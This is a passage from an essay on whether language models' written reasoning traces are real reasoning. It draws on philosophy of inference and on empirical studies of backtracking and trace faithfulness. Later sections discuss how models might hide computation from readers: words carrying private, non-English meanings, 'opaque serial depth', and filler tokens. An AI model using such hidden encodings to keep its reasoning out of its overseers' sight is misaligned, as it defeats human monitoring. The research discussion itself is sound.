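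A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle takes away only a face, so the teacher changes the rule to allow only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then removes boundary triangles in an order that splits the network in two, and the teacher has to amend the rule again. These objections damage only the proof. Another pupil then describes a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it. The outer and inner surfaces each give 2, so the total is 4 and the formula itself fails. One pupil wants to give up the formula, and another redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube.

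Lakatos took the arguments from history, which he recounts in footnotes. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube counterexample shortly after Cauchy's proof appeared. He had seen crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's collection. Almost eighty years later, the mathematician Ernest de Jonquières still wrote that Cauchy had put the formula beyond doubt. Lakatos concludes that mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism". A false step in a proof shows where the proof needs work, and repairing it can produce a better theorem.

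The comparison with a trace is imperfect, because other people find the teacher's mistakes in Lakatos's classroom, while a model writing a trace alone has to find its own. Not all mathematics proceeds this way, either. A blog post, *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), agrees with Lakatos that dialogue is important but finds that his scheme doesn't fit the mathematical discussions the blog's contributors had been having.

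Philosophers of science distinguish the "context of discovery," in which someone comes up with an idea, from the "context of justification," in which people test and defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* explains that this distinction dominated the field for much of the twentieth century. Karl Popper held that having an idea neither needs nor allows logical analysis, so logic begins with testing. On that view, the mathematician's false starts are a matter for psychology. Since the 1970s, more philosophers have argued that discovery is itself reasoning. No method guarantees success, but some ways of searching are better than others, and Simon and Newell's rules of thumb are an attempt to identify the better ones.

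People often judge traces by the standards they would use for a finished justification. Quanta Magazine, for example, describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps "that logically follow from each other". The notes that lead to a published proof usually don't fit that description, even though the proof itself does.

Mathematicians remove failed attempts from the proofs they publish. Lakatos complains about this in "The deductivist versus the heuristic approach", an appendix to *Proofs and Refutations* (Cambridge University Press, reissued 2015), where he writes that the deductivist style "hides the struggle, hides the adventure". A textbook may open with a definition so complicated that readers can't see how anyone thought of it. Often someone built the definition to exclude a counterexample that the textbook doesn't mention.

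Much the same happens between a model's trace and its final answer. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts the steps in both by the kind of thinking they express. Steps that evaluate something make up 18.8% of the traces but only 5.4% of the answers. Li, Fan and colleagues could see only the answers of three commercial reasoning models, and exploration took up less than 1% of the text for each model. Someone who read only those answers might think the models had solved the problems without exploring.

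The distinction allows for dead ends and for mistakes that the solver later repairs, but not for mistakes that remain in the final argument, because a proof has to justify its result however the solver found it.

### Imitation as a form of reasoning

Hendrik Kempt, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen University, and Alon Lavie, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, agree with the sceptics that a reasoning model imitates a person thinking out loud. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), they argue that this doesn't count against the model. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that a system can have this ability purely through its behaviour. A reasoning model writes out steps, tests them and uses what it has written to go further. If the imitation yields new information in this way, they consider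 it a kind of reasoning.

People learn to reason by imitation too. Children copy others before they grasp the principles, and adults use shortcuts they have learned but couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie conclude that understanding is useful but not necessary for some kinds of reasoning. They therefore want to retire the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that string together probable words without understanding them. They think the phrase suited earlier models but not reasoning models, which, unlike parrots, can learn from their own output.

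Kempt and Lavie claim less than their title suggests. They call simulated reasoning a subset of what people do, and brittle because models lack common sense and direct contact with the world. An error in one step can carry through to the answer. Felin and Holweg (2024) had argued that real reasoning requires expectations about causes, which statistics alone can't supply. Kempt and Lavie reply that some people may reason in a way no simulation will match, but that most people usually don't reason like Aristotle or Newton.

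They also consider whether a trace describes a similar process in the model's hidden computation, and find little reason to believe so far that it does. Their argument doesn't depend on this, because on their account an unfaithful trace could still be reasoning as long as the model uses what it has written.

The argument needs more support in two places. A pocket calculator also solves problems, and whether a machine does so by an intellectual capacity of its own is the point in dispute. The argument also assumes that models learn from their own output and correct themselves. The maze models trained on swapped traces show why this needs checking. An observer judging by appearances would have thought they were working through a problem that their text did not address.

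### The flawless reasoner

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks the sceptics hold models to a standard that nobody meets. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, he responds to an Arizona State University paper that described language models as imitators of reasoning-like text and said they "are not principled reasoners". The paper criticised models for leaning on familiar templates, including irrelevant details, overthinking easy problems and giving up on hard ones. Goedecke answers that people do all of these things, that even experts often reason badly outside their own field, and that the principled reasoner "simply does not exist". He argues that anyone who calls machine reasoning fake should either test people on the same task or define real reasoning precisely.

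This is a good reply to any test that people would also fail, but it doesn't show that models reason, because the same fault can have different causes. A tired clerk and a worn adding machine, for example, may both drop a digit. Goedecke also sees no reason to be surprised that models reason like people, since they learn from human writing. A sceptic could use the same fact to explain why models merely sound like people.

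Goedecke suggests that reasoning, unlike mere computation, involves choosing among several approaches. A program that moves every letter one place along the alphabet is only computing, he says, because it can't notice that it has gone the wrong way and try something else. This is why he considers "wait" the most important word in a trace. As a definition, this is too broad because it includes the A\* search program from the maze experiment, and too narrow because it excludes someone who deduces that E is 9 without changing direction.

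Bubeck makes the bolder claim that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. He made it when Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used outside help, such as the proof-checking program Lean, to produce its proof on the unit distance problem. Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason, and he referred the magazine to the chain of thought that OpenAI had released. If the model worked alone, only the model could have caught its errors along the way. In that respect it was like Schoenfeld's mathematician. But two human experts had rewritten the released text with the help of another model, so it is weak evidence that the original working resembled a person's.

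### From mess to reasoning

The errors also support this view. Pupils working out a proof cross things out, which they wouldn't need to do if they had memorized it. Similarly, a model whose trace goes wrong and then recovers seems unlikely to be reciting.

How much this shows depends on the alternative. Evidence supports one explanation over another to the extent that the first makes it more probable. If the alternative is that the model recites finished solutions, the ratio to consider is

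P(errors and repairs | working it out) / P(errors and repairs | reciting a finished solution)

This should be large, because finished solutions rarely contain errors and repairs. A messy trace is therefore good evidence against plain recitation. But Kambhampati doesn't claim that models recite. For his view the relevant ratio is

P(errors and repairs | working it out) / P(errors and repairs | imitating people who work things out)

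and this may be close to one. The text that models learn from includes drafts, forum discussions and worked corrections, and some developers add traces written by other models. A model that had learned only the manner would produce errors and repairs as well.

Some traces do sound like reasoning with no real reasoning behind the words. One trace in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) mentions "references I found" and later settles on 47, citing the time spent and "the references I recall". This would make sense from a person who had looked something up, but it makes much less sense from a model working alone. The same study found that speculative hypotheses and analogies are more common in failed traces. It suggests that models may turn to them after earlier attempts have failed, which people also do.

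Simon and Newell were careful not to overstate how closely their own programs resembled human thinking. Their Logic Theorist found proofs in symbolic logic, a task that takes thought when people do it. They said this proved only that such a program was sufficient for the task. The program would explain human thinking only to the extent that it found proofs by the same processes as people, and they called their evidence for that slender.

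They also saw that similar behaviour can come from the problem itself. People work out the letters of DONALD + GERALD in much the same order because the arithmetic almost forces them to, and a machine that used the column method would do the same. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares people and models on everyday reasoning, found that people answered a question correctly less often when R1's trace on it was longer, even after controlling for question type. This may be because R1 and people share a way of thinking, or only because the same questions are hard for both.

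According to Simon and Newell, we learn most about a solver from problems at the limit of the solver's ability. If so, failures should be better evidence than successes of whether models think like people. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. They found nearly all of the 28 elements of reasoning they looked for, including verification and backtracking, in the models. But when people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know, whereas the models' traces remained highly coherent even when the models went wrong.

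Models also tended to start building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was. When people and models reasoned successfully, they began with the problem's main features and constraints, much as Schoenfeld's mathematician did. When the researchers told the strongest models to follow the order of successful traces, accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points. Bubeck's claim looks doubtful as a general description of models, although a system can reason without reasoning as people do.

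Whether a correction addresses the specific mistake is a better test than overall resemblance. A model can learn to write "wait" on any problem, but writing "25 × 2 is 50" helps only if it had the product wrong. Research on when models change course has produced mixed evidence.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that answers multiple-choice questions through hidden computation, without writing a trace. The researchers tracked its preferred answer at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. It was more accurate in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model can't be copying the word "wait", because it writes no words, so at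 least some backtracking is more than imitated wording. However, only about half of the switches led to the correct answer.

By contrast, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) studies small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a mixture of direct solutions and traces with backtracking. The models backtracked on factual questions, where it made them less accurate, and backtracked too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. Their choice of approach correlated more with irrelevant features of the wording than with the structure of the problem. Whether a response started with "Let" or "To" could change its length, structure and accuracy. These results are what one would expect if the models had learned what backtracking looks like but not when to do it.

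Those who count traces as reasoning have to show that repairs respond to errors. Researchers could plant a mistake in a trace and test whether the model flags it as wrong more often than it flags a correct step, and whether the repair changes the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorization, in which a system reproduces near-exact copies of text it has seen, and from what it calls comprehension, in which the system relies on learned patterns of words that occur together. All three can give correct answers, so a correct answer alone is not enough to show reasoning, and the paper recommends evaluating the process. Success on problems unlike anything in the training data would also support the case for reasoning, and so would signs that the model's hidden computation changes course when the text does.

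Models have read a great deal of human thinking, but that alone doesn't prove the sceptics' case. Sceptics would also have to show that models trained on ordinary language reflect and backtrack about as often when nothing is wrong, or that researchers can remove or replace the passages where they do so without making the answers worse. The swapped-trace experiment came close to showing the second with small maze models, but less so with Qwen3-8B.

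## What philosophers require before something counts as reasoning

Whether a model's repairs respond to its errors is something researchers can test, but the result won't settle whether the model reasons unless people agree on what reasoning is. Philosophers don't agree. Some reserve the word for a person who appreciates why a conclusion follows, and others apply it to apes and birds. Most of their accounts are about people or animals, so it helps to try them all on the same short trace. Suppose someone asks a model whether 54 is a multiple of 4, and the trace runs:

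> Every multiple of 4 is even. 54 is even, so 54 is a multiple of 4. Wait, that doesn't follow, because 6 is even and isn't a multiple of 4. 4 × 13 = 52, which leaves 2. So 54 isn't a multiple of 4.

The second sentence commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". The rest of the trace rules out that step with a counterexample and reaches the right answer by division.

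### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian of New York University has the most demanding account. Under his "taking condition", people who infer something must take their premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. He introduced it to separate inference from one thought merely causing another. His example is a depressive who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought leads to the second because of its content, but the depressive isn't concluding anything from it.

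Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, lists three features that make inference important to the theory of knowledge: the premises become the thinker's reason for believing the conclusion, the belief then rests on a good or bad reason, and the thinker is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, he notes, but we don't hold people responsible for it. Valaris makes a similar distinction in *What Reasoning Might Be*. We can criticize someone who makes a bad inference as hasty or biased, whereas misreading a face is more like suffering an optical illusion.

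Boghossian doesn't require slow or deliberate thought. Someone who believes that it rained and immediately concludes that the streets are wet has still made an inference, because they can tacitly take the rain to support that conclusion, just as they can follow the rules for unlocking their phone without thinking about them anymore. He counts children as capable of reasoning, but not animals, the visual system or machines. He argues only briefly against machines, saying that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

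By this standard no part of the trace about 54 is reasoning. The words "That doesn't follow" don't by themselves show that the model judged whether one claim supports another. It would need beliefs that it could base on other beliefs, and control over what it concluded. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, describes it as controversial whether language models have beliefs at all. If they don't, then on accounts like Boghossian's they can't reason. A trace without the mistake would fail this standard for the same reasons.

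Boghossian originally held that an inference ends with the thinker judging the conclusion to be true. Wright (2012) objected that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they take to be false, hoping to show that they are false. Boghossian's later paper allows for suppositions. Without that allowance, much of the exploration in a mathematician's notes, including dead ends, wouldn't count as inference.

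### The tortoise's demand

The best-known objection to the taking condition comes from a story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but won't accept the conclusion Z until Achilles writes down a further premise:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C as well, then asks for another:

(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

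Months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

If taking is a belief that A and B support Z, the thinker seems to be in Achilles's position. The belief works as an extra premise, and the thinker must then take the longer list of premises to support Z. Boghossian replies that the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so they need no earlier inference. A taking also needs no further inference to have an effect, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left doesn't have to reason from that intention during the rally.

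Critics doubt that this stops the regress. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, endorses Marcus's reply that if an inference needs some state to support it, then that state also needs support, whether it is a belief or an intuition. Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, tries to save the taking condition by treating taking as an aspect of believing, so that it adds no separate belief.

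In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) reject the requirement that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion. They think that children and animals can probably reason without having a concept of support. They also ask how a taking could be rational. The belief that fingerprints on a weapon point to the butler, for example, seems to result from an earlier inference, which would need its own taking. They then offer a simpler explanation in response to each argument for the condition. For instance, they explain that an invalid inference is faulty because inference is supposed to preserve truth, so we needn't assume that the thinker also held a false belief about support.

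Some philosophers who reject the taking condition still hold a weaker requirement, that someone who infers treats the premises as if they supported the conclusion and is committed to their doing so. It would therefore be irrational to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes are no evidence about tests." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (Hlobil, 2014) compares such statements to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it's raining, but I don't believe it", and argues that a theory of inference should explain why they are irrational instead of meeting the taking condition.

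The trace about 54 briefly has this form when it concludes that 54 is a multiple of 4 and then continues "that doesn't follow". Standing by both statements would be irrational, but the model abandons the conclusion, as a rational person would. For anyone who accepts only the weaker requirement, how the model treats a rejected conclusion matters more than whether it has an inner appreciation of support.

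### Undertaking and withdrawing commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasoning centres on commitment. Muhammad explains the account in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* and applies it to a language model. Speakers who assert a claim commit themselves to it, and other people may then draw out its consequences and hold them to those consequences. Speakers are entitled to a claim as long as they can defend it. They can lose that entitlement if the claim turns out to be incompatible with another of their commitments, and they then have to repair or withdraw what they said.

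Brandom is motivated by a theory of meaning. He argues that understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out, given whatever else one accepts. For example, "It's red" is a reason to think a berry is ripe if one accepts that it's a raspberry, but unripe if one accepts that it's a blackberry.

Judged by its text alone, the trace does very well. "54 is a multiple of 4" is a commitment, the counterexample removes the entitlement to it, and the last sentence withdraws the claim by contradicting it. But the model's later output must also be consistent with the withdrawal. If its final answer recommended splitting 54 people into four equal teams, the model would still be relying on the claim it had supposedly given up.

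For Brandom, assertion is a social practice in which others hold a speaker to their claims. Most companies hide raw traces from users, so users can't hold the model to what it writes there. The final answer is therefore a better candidate for an assertion than the trace, which is more like a private draft.

In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and examined its answers rather than its reasoning trace. Claude's first answer recommended regulation instead of a ban, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told Claude to assume that long-term studies had found that these companions worsen users' mental health. Claude replied that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and make a ban easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes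 that Claude was better at describing a revision than at making one.

One exchange is weak evidence, and hedging was a reasonable response to studies that Muhammad had only stipulated. He also raises the objection that the standard is too high for people, who forget what they said and pass off their reversals as "nuance". The trace about 54 includes the plain reversal he was looking for, though reversals are much easier in arithmetic than in a policy debate.

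### Rules built into the system

Responsibility and social practice drop out of the next account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, ask only what kind of mental process inference is. At its core they find the "bare inferential transition", a step from one state, A, to another, B, that meets three conditions:

1. A and B have parts that combine as words do in a sentence.
2. A rule built into the system leads from states with A's structure to states with B's structure.
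3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

Someone who thinks "Bertha is a brown cow" can go on to think "Bertha is a cow". The same rule leads from any thought of the form "X is an AN" to "X is an N", where A is an adjective and N is a noun. For a rule to be built in, the system must follow it unless something interferes. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or even represent it, so the inference doesn't need the extra premise that Lewis Carroll's Tortoise demands.

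Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Associations don't respond to evidence this way. To break one, the person has to repeatedly encounter each of the associated things without the other.

The pair wanted to include unconscious inference, which Boghossian's focus on the person tends to leave out. They cite an experiment in which people saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, even though the statement had mentioned p too. Inferring p from q would be affirming the consequent, the fallacy in the trace. People seem to have unconsciously made the valid inference but not the invalid one.

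On this account, some parts of the trace can therefore be inferences while others are not. If "even" merely triggered "multiple of 4", the first step was an association, not an inference. It may instead have been what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a performance error, in which something disrupts a system that has the right rule, as aphasia can stop someone who knows English from producing a sentence. They also don't rule out that a system's built-in logic might be bad. The repair could still be an inference in any of these cases.

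The answer then depends on the model's hidden computation. The sentences in a trace have parts that combine in the right way, but that doesn't show the model uses this structure to get from one sentence to the next. Millière and Buckner describe a study of a small network trained to trace variables through simple programs, where *a* might equal *b* and *b* might equal 7. Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a mechanism that worked whatever the variables and values were. Millière and Buckner say such mechanisms approximate bare inferential transitions, but they leave open whether this one performs genuine ones, partly because it isn't clear that the network's internal states have a sentence-like format.

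They also regard the account as stringent, and one of its consequences is hard to accept. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" as an inference only if the thinker also uses the premise that red things are coloured, and otherwise class it as an association.

### Procedures that work on any content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which doesn't depend on a sentence-like format or a logical rule. In content-specific computation, a system has learned to go from a particular input to a particular output. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". In non-content-specific computation, the same procedure applies whatever the input is about. Anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and "P" can conclude "Q" without knowing anything about P or Q. In *Moving beyond content-specific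 computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea says he thinks human conceptual reasoning draws on both kinds, since each makes up for the other's weaknesses, so he doesn't equate reasoning with the second kind alone.

Both kinds could have produced the trace. The number 6 is an obvious counterexample, and 4 × 13 = 52 is common enough to have appeared many times in the training data, so the whole repair might consist of learned links. A general procedure would explain the repair better if the model also caught the fallacy in problems about seven-digit numbers or invented words.

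Content also affects people's reasoning. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and they do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of similar effects in language models. They also cite a study that found a general mechanism for syllogisms inside these models, though the models' stored knowledge about the world could override it. A model that fails when the content is strange may therefore still have a general procedure.

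### A lower bound for animals

Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote the survey, had earlier tried to identify the minimum requirements for rational inference. Kever's *UH Philosopher Recognized for Work on Animals and Rational Thought* reports that his paper on the question won the American Philosophical Association's 2018 Article Prize. Buckner argued that many animal species show "executive control" in their decisions, acting in ways that philosophers had long thought required language. On his account, an animal can reason by judging how similar things are, using mental maps or models, and can follow rules of thumb suited to its environment instead of the rules of logic.

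The animals that motivate accounts of this kind do more than react. In an experiment Melis describes, an ape sees an experimenter hide food in one of two cups behind a screen. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other cup without checking it first. This looks like the inference "P or Q; not P; so Q", but the ape may be updating a mental picture rather than using logic.

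Millière and Buckner write that to meet this bound, a language model's hidden computation would have to use general procedures that are sensitive to structure, rather than just activate memorized patterns. Even the mistake about 54 might then be reasoning. A quarter of whole numbers are multiples of 4, but half of even numbers are, so learning that a number is even doubles the probability that it is a multiple of 4. A system that judged by resemblance would have a reason for its first guess, though a weak one.

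Boghossian would say that this sets the bar too low. Hilary Kornblith similarly proposed that any interaction between mental representations based on their content is reasoning. Boghossian gave the depressive as a counterexample, since his gloomy second thought also depends on the content of the first. A defender of the lower bound would have to explain why an ape's choice is based on the empty cup in a way that the gloomy thought isn't based on the thought about having fun.

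### Whose standard?

A thinker who makes mistakes can still count as reasoning under any of these accounts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum class some bad steps as associations, but because of what produced them, not because they are wrong. A fallacy is ordinarily bad reasoning, but it is still reasoning. Melis says a theory of inference should cover people who draw conclusions their premises don't support.

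The mistake in the trace about 54 does not by itself show that the model reasons, though some might treat it as evidence. Something can be wrong only if there is a standard it fails to meet, which is why a stone can't roll downhill incorrectly. But that standard may come from someone other than the model. A faulty pocket calculator gets sums wrong because its designers meant it to get them right.

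Philosophers face the same problem when they try to explain how any internal state can be wrong about the world. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger but bees sometimes trigger too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. The usual solution is to ask what evolution or learning selected the state to do. If it was selected to detect flies, then it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

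In a language model, training does the selecting, and different kinds of training set different standards for success. A base model learns to predict text, so if a pupil's homework says "54 is a multiple of 4", the model succeeds by predicting those words even though they are false. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers adds a standard by which a false answer is a failure, but a false step is a failure only if it leads to a false answer.

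Millière and Buckner also mention an argument that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because such training favours factually accurate output. If so, truth can be a standard for more than the model's final answers. Otherwise, the case that the model has a standard of its own is stronger for its answers than for its steps, and many of the mistakes that readers find in traces may be mistakes only by the readers' standard.

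Self-correction might supply the missing standard. Buckner proposed, in an earlier theory summarized in the survey, that a state represents whatever the agent's own error-correction tends to make it a better indicator of. But writing "wait" in a trace changes only the text, not the model's parameters, so it isn't clear that this is the kind of correction he had in mind.

### What the repair responds to

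A model that wrote "wait, that doesn't follow" after mistakes but seldom after sound steps would need some way to distinguish the two. This would be true even if, as a sceptic will say, the model writes those words because they often come after a mistake. It might detect the invalid step, or it might detect something that tends to accompany one, such as an answer that arrives unusually early.

Melis imagines a football fan, Sam, who hears that Barcelona won and infers that Real Madrid lost. The inference is good, since the two teams played each other that day. But Sam hates Real Madrid and would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any news. A thinker who is sensitive to whether premises support a conclusion wouldn't do that, and would also give up a conclusion on learning that one of its premises was false.

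The same test applies to the trace. If the model still wrote "Wait, that doesn't follow" after a sound step, such as "56 is 4 × 14, and 54 is 2 less, so 54 isn't a multiple of 4", it would be no more responsive to validity than Sam is.

A model would not need beliefs about validity to pass. Melis suggests that people and animals often rely on feelings of being right or wrong, which attach to a step without describing it. In one kind of experiment, subjects judge whether a pattern is dense or sparse. They get a reward for a correct choice and a time-out for a wrong one, but they can skip the trial. People and other animals tend to skip the borderline cases, apparently without having to think about their own uncertainty. A numerical signal in a model's hidden computation could do a similar job, whether or not the model feels anything.

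Such a signal could still count if it were unreliable, because the human signal, a feeling of rightness, is unreliable too. Melis cites experiments in which people's feelings of rightness followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than the validity of the argument.

Researchers can also look for the signal directly in the model's internal state. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers can check whether its internal state represented the subject as plural, then change that state to singular and see whether the verb changes too. For a repair, they would look for a state that marks the step as faulty before the word "wait" appears, and test whether altering it removes the repair.

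### How much of the dispute is verbal

Millière and Buckner write that the debate over whether language models reason is "characteristically muddled by potential verbal disputes". One way to find out how much of the debate is verbal is to stop using the word "reasoning" and see what people still disagree about.

Much of the disagreement between Boghossian and Kornblith is about terminology. Boghossian says it is "up to us to say what we're interested in", and he stipulates that he is interested in transitions for which people are responsible. He grants that sensitivity to content may explain what we call inference in animals and machines. Both philosophers could watch an ape choose the right cup, agree on everything that happened in its head, and still disagree about what to call it. Højer's proposal to say "inference" instead of "reasoning" for language models is also partly a choice of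 terminology.

Other disagreements would remain even if no one used the word "reasoning". People could still disagree about whether a model uses a general procedure or a collection of learned links, and whether its written steps contribute to the answer. Both are questions about the model's hidden computation. Millière and Buckner point out that when people work on a scratchpad, each step is a key input to the next, but that this isn't necessarily true of reasoning models. Their evidence comes mainly from 2025 work by Kambhampati's group, including its experiments with irrelevant traces, so it is limited by the small models used there.

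In their survey, Millière and Buckner call the case for reasoning in language models "somewhat tenuous" if reasoning requires beliefs and endorsement. They find increasingly suggestive evidence that the models can meet a weaker standard, which requires only regular transitions between structured representations, "in principle, if not in practice".

Boghossian's definition also claims that reasoners are responsible for their conclusions, which isn't a claim about the meaning of words. Even a model that met every weaker standard here could wrongly tell an organizer that 54 people can form four equal teams, and meeting those standards would not settle who was to blame.

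## Whether the written steps affect the answer

The third position is that reasoning takes place in a model's hidden computation, and that the written steps are a by-product or a place to store results. If so, the quality of those steps might not show how well the model reasoned, or whether it reasoned at all. To test this, researchers have to find out whether and how the written steps affect the answer.

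Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations for why models answer better after writing a trace. If the meaning of the text causes the improvement, changing a relevant step should change the answer. If the extra computing time causes it, a model should gain as much from spending that time in other ways. If hidden computation causes it, the answer should often form inside the model before it appears in the text, and researchers should be able to change the answer by altering the model's internal state.

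Wang thinks the evidence favours hidden computation, but treats this only as a working assumption. Few experiments separate the three explanations, because a longer trace gives a model both more text and more computing time. Wang also allows exceptions, such as systems that pass the written steps to a separate program, which works out the answer from them. In those systems, the text is plainly part of the reasoning.

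Text computes nothing by itself, and neither do the figures a person writes down during long division, so the position that written steps do no reasoning is trivial if taken too literally. It is more useful to ask whether the model's hidden computation takes the written steps as input, and whether it uses their English meaning.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe how a model could depend on its text even if the text didn't explain its reasoning. They imagine someone solving a problem with a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the solver's memory resets, and between resets the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave most of the thinking unwritten. A language model is in much the same position, because it generates one token at a time and only the text carries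 over between steps. Models also cache earlier internal results to save time, but they could recompute all of these from the text.

The Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, illustrate the difference between storing results and explaining them. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs the 14 to get the 42, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions. The program would work equally well if it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 when it read the number back, so that its record ran 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Levy and colleagues suggest that a model's words, such as "I need to reconsider this approach", might likewise stand for something other than their English meaning.

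The example shows only that a model could use "14" to mean something other than 14. Language models learn from text in which 14 means 14, so the ordinary meaning is probably the easiest for them to learn. Anyone who thinks a particular model uses a different meaning needs evidence from that model.

### Why writing helps

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. In one pass through the stack, a chain of calculations that each depend on the last therefore can't have many more steps than there are layers. Writing a token gets around this limit by feeding a result from the top of the stack back in at the bottom.

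Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the problem is to find where each one ends up after a list of a thousand swaps. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten stages instead of a thousand. But a long enough list will still need more stages than the network has layers. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every swap only has to handle one swap at a time.

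Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, if it does enough work in parallel at each stage. Complexity theorists believe that this class excludes both the cup problem and the problem of whether a route connects two points in a network. A transformer can solve both with a long enough trace.

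*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without steps that a person could interpret. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for comparing models. In open models, this measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Designs that loop within a single round, such as the "recurrent depth" that OpenAI reportedly planned for Astra, could increase it much faster.

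When a problem needs a longer chain of calculations than a model's layers allow, the model has to write some of its intermediate results into the text. For current designs, this is the best general reason to think that traces matter. It also fits the finding on artificial word problems, where a model trained on swapped traces did well on short calculations and badly on long ones. But the intermediate results could be in any code the model can read back, so the argument doesn't show that the text means what it appears to mean.

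### Rows of dots

Pfau and colleagues also showed that a model can sometimes benefit from extra tokens that carry no information. Each of their problems was a list of digit strings, and the model had to decide whether any three added to zero in every place, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. A helpful trace gives the sum of every pair (11, 74, 28, 83, 37, 90). The model then only has to find a third string that cancels one of the sums.

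The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on some examples with these traces and others with rows of dots instead. With dots alone, it solved the problem perfectly. Models that had to answer immediately did much worse on long lists, even after five times as many training steps.

The dots helped because no pair sum depends on another, so the network can compute a different sum at each dot's position at the same time. But every dot is the same token, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom of the stack. Dots therefore let the network do more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps, so they can't solve the cup problem. The models also didn't learn to use the dots effectively when the traces in the training data had steps that depended on earlier steps.

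Commercial models of the time did not benefit from dots, but some newer ones do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems without a trace. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the answer. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well. With a real trace the model got 90.6% right, so meaningless text added only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 45 for a real trace. Meaningless text can also lower accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on generated arithmetic problems, from 53.2% to 31.8%.

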